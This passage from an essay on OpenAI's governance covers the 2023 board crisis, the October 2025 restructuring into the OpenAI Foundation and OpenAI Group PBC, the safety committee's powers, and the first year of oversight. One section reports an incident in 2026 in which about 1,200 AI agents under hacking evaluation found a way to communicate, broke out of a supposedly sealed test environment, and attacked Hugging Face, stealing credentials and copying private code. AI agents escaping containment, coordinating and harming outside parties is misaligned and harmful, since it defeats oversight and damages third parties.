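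The pressure came from OpenAI's staff and from Microsoft. Altman threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and about 90% of employees signed in support, according to Lovely. Employees were about to sell some of their equity to investors in a tender offer. One former employee who signed told Lovely that people had "millions of dollars on the line," and that many did not trust Altman but thought the company would die if he did not return. OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the idea that money was the only motive, and no reason to doubt that the employees were sincere. One anonymous account is not enough to establish why hundreds of people signed. Still, because the 2019 structure gave staff a share in the profits, the employees the board most needed to persuade had a financial reason to resist it.

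Microsoft had no seat on the board at the time, but Fortune (2023) described OpenAI that week as a commercial entity under Microsoft's "de-facto control." OpenAI's lawyers later rejected that description. Microsoft had influence even without a vote because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, and no clause in OpenAI's certificate could have prevented that.

The episode weakens the second premise of the April letter but does not refute it. Dismissing a popular chief executive without warning is one of the hardest things a board can attempt. Delaying one product or insisting on another month of tests would give employees much less reason to leave. The signatories also wanted a stronger board, with its own staff and budget, expertise in AI, and prompt answers from management. The 2023 board's failure supports those demands as much as it supports the view that control was worthless.

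Nonprofit control matters most if OpenAI ever has to honor its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it. Directors who answered to investors would find that promise very hard to keep. The former employees wrote that shareholders would have an incentive to "race ahead to catch up" instead. A nonprofit board could at least order the company to stop, but the staff might not obey, since in 2023 nearly all of them were prepared to follow Altman to a larger company.

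The nonprofit's legal status also gave people outside OpenAI power over the business, which the events of 2023 did not test. Because a charity controlled the business, two attorneys general could question the plan, and after talks with them OpenAI dropped its proposal to end that control. Employees could not undo this by threatening to resign. The December plan would have removed most of that outside power, which is a stronger reason to call the plan a betrayal of the mission than anything in the board's own record. Even with that outside power in place, daily oversight is still left to the nonprofit. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain (2026) reported early signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the PBC as closely as the restructuring agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to do so.

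## Did the final deal meet the objections?

The deal OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025, met the critics' main objection only for decisions about safety and security. On those, a committee of the nonprofit can halt the company's plans, and the company's directors are barred from considering investors' interests. On most other matters, the directors balance the mission against profit, as they would have under the December 2024 plan. The deal also removed the profit caps.

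The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after winning 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

### Control of the board

The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint directors and a right to remove them. Its financial stake is separate, so it could sell all of its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Aguilar and Bracy pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Under the agreement with California's attorney general, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the company, and the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to either.

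According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. With those holdings, the other shareholders would have needed Microsoft's votes to reach two-thirds of all shares without the Foundation, and the Foundation would still have chosen the replacement. But the Foundation's share of the vote shrinks whenever the company issues new shares.

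### What counts as a safety decision

Under the PBC's certificate, directors must consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter but covers fewer decisions than the clause critics asked for in May 2025, which would have put the mission first in every decision. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not explicitly cover other conflicts between money and mission, such as lobbying.

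The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can demand precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

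Outsiders cannot tell how far these powers reach. The California agreement defines them partly by reference to a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published, and the contract is not public either. For example, OpenAI might adopt a training method that made its models cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The directors would have to ignore the savings if this were a safety decision, but could weigh them like any other business benefit if it were an engineering decision.

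### Delaying a model under the three structures

In a clearer hypothetical case, OpenAI has a model ready to sell, but its testers want three more months to find out whether it could help someone break into computer networks. The delay would cost $2 billion in sales.

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could itself order a delay in releasing a model, and it had to put the mission first. If the board released a model recklessly, the attorneys general could act against it.

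The December 2024 plan would have let the PBC's directors decide whether to delay or release a model, and only large shareholders could have sued over that decision. The nonprofit might have been one of those shareholders, but it would have had no power to stop the release.

Under the final deal, the PBC's directors must ignore the $2 billion. If they want to release the model anyway, the committee can stop them. If the committee lets a dangerous release through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general can act against the Foundation's directors, and California can go to San Francisco Superior Court over a breach of its agreement.

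| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's directors | The PBC's directors, but the Foundation's committee can order a halt |
| Under what duty | Mission first | Balance the mission, shareholders' money and the people affected | Mission only |
| Whether the lost sales count | Only after the mission | Yes | No |
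| Who can enforce the duty | Attorneys general | Shareholders with at least 2% | Attorneys general |

For this kind of decision, the final deal is much closer to the 2019 structure than to the December plan. The attorneys general may even watch OpenAI more closely than before. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

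The deal did less to meet objections about what to do with AGI, the decision the 2019 structure was built around. The Foundation has lost the right to govern AGI, which Altman had described to Congress, and keeps only its powers over safety and the board. Microsoft's rights no longer stop at AGI, so OpenAI can no longer choose never to sell it. An independent panel must also verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has built AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

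The Charter survived in a weaker form. The PBC must publish it, including its promise to help a safer rival, as the principles it will use to pursue the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but noted that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate, where it would have been legally binding.

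### What the Foundation got for the profit caps

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Before that, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the business, plus the right to everything above the caps on investors' returns. It now gets about $26 of every $100 that shareholders gain, starting with the first dollar, but no larger share if returns become enormous. The trade is good for the charity if OpenAI becomes an ordinary very large company, but probably bad if AGI produces the kind of wealth the caps were designed for.

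A warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price, makes up for some of the loss. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price is above that threshold. A 26% stake worth $130 billion values the company at $500 billion, so the threshold is about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the link between the company's success and the Foundation's resources as an advantage, because a richer Foundation can give more away. Not For Private Gain raised concerns about the same link. The committee that can halt a release answers to a charity that gets richer if the company grows fast.

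Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in the company and had now given up much of their value. Not For Private Gain said the new stake was unlikely to match the old one, but that nobody could make a full assessment while OpenAI withheld the terms of the caps and the warrant.

A tax filing shows that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started that year with about $14 million. Its percentage stake has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that if all of that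 money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake dropped to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

The Foundation has spent very little of this so far. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. That $1 billion is 0.6% of the assets in the filing. A private foundation would have to pay out 5% a year, or about $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and has no minimum, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explained. But nearly all its wealth is stock in a company that has not yet listed, which is much harder to spend than cash. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for health and for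 "AI resilience," meaning technical protection against AI's risks, but gave no timetable when it made the promise.

### The verdicts

Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended the deal, saying it puts safety and security first. Her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, said it had hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms. Taylor said talks with the attorneys general had led to several changes that left OpenAI better off, and called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." That may well be true, but he was comparing OpenAI with companies that were never controlled by a charity.

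The consumer group Public Citizen called the deal "impermissible" the day it closed, because it believed the restructuring subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission." Both descriptions can be true, because the deal is much better than what OpenAI proposed in December 2024 but worse for the mission than the structure it had before. Much of the disagreement depends on which of those two people compare the deal with. Tegmark and FLI do not appear to have given a verdict.

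### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken the charitable commitments attached to his donations. The case went to trial in federal court in the spring of 2026 but was decided that May on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim.

Because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, the court did not need to decide whether OpenAI had made him a binding promise or broken one. It also did not find that the restructuring served OpenAI's mission. A ruling on the merits would have been narrower than it might seem, because Musk's case rested on his own donations. California's agreement with OpenAI states that it does not determine either side's rights in any other litigation.

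Evidence from the *Musk v. Altman* trial showed business ties between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders had a personal stake, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published around the deal's first anniversary. About two months after signing the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held equity. Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that a director put private interests first, but they matter because the deal requires most PBC directors to be independent and lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

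### The first year of oversight

Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had held up others by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee has real power. It would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

The deal's hardest test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities in what should have been a sealed environment. Roughly 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain concluded from OpenAI's own disclosures that the company could have foreseen and avoided the incident. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked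 suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were behind the attack.

A veto over releases could not have prevented any of this, because the models were still in testing. The committee also has authority over development, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The company also paused some training and testing of Astra, its next model, and promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release.

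Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the incident. The suspicion is reasonable, but the incident doesn't prove a breach, because the rule governs what directors may consider, and people who care only about the mission can still make a bad safety decision. Proving a breach would require records of why OpenAI resumed the tests.

The review had stronger evidence about staffing. It found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. When asked at the trial about staff for safety research, Taylor said the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." The California agreement requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, any people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its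 mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. So if the committee needs more help, the board could probably get it by asking the PBC.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, but this did not change its legally binding mission. *OpenAI Report Card* treated the omission as removing safety from the mission, a complaint that has been widely repeated. The binding mission is in the certificate of incorporation, and California's agreement kept its wording in place. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI. The change in the filing reflects how OpenAI likes to present itself, but it does not loosen any director's duty.

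### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the deal closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance." But it also meant that everyone on the committee with the power to overrule the PBC's directors, except its chair, was a PBC director. They are supposed to consider only the mission when they meet as the committee, but to balance it against profit when they meet as the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could do this consistently.

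In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a financial company that is an OpenAI customer. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* credited OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement on control "but not the intent," since nine of the 11 directors still served on both boards. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's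 board, which could mean someone already there in October 2025. But Delaware described the condition simply as two nonprofit-only directors, and even the critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfied it.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% chance within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Taylor said Christiano's judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. Some AI safety researchers who replied to the statement were disappointed, and one argued that ties to OpenAI had led people in the field, himself included, to act with less integrity. Christiano said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders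 should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

Outsiders had little information to judge by. The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but it had not published a report by September 2026. The attorneys general can find out more. California's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and its decision not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given it accurate information with no material omissions.
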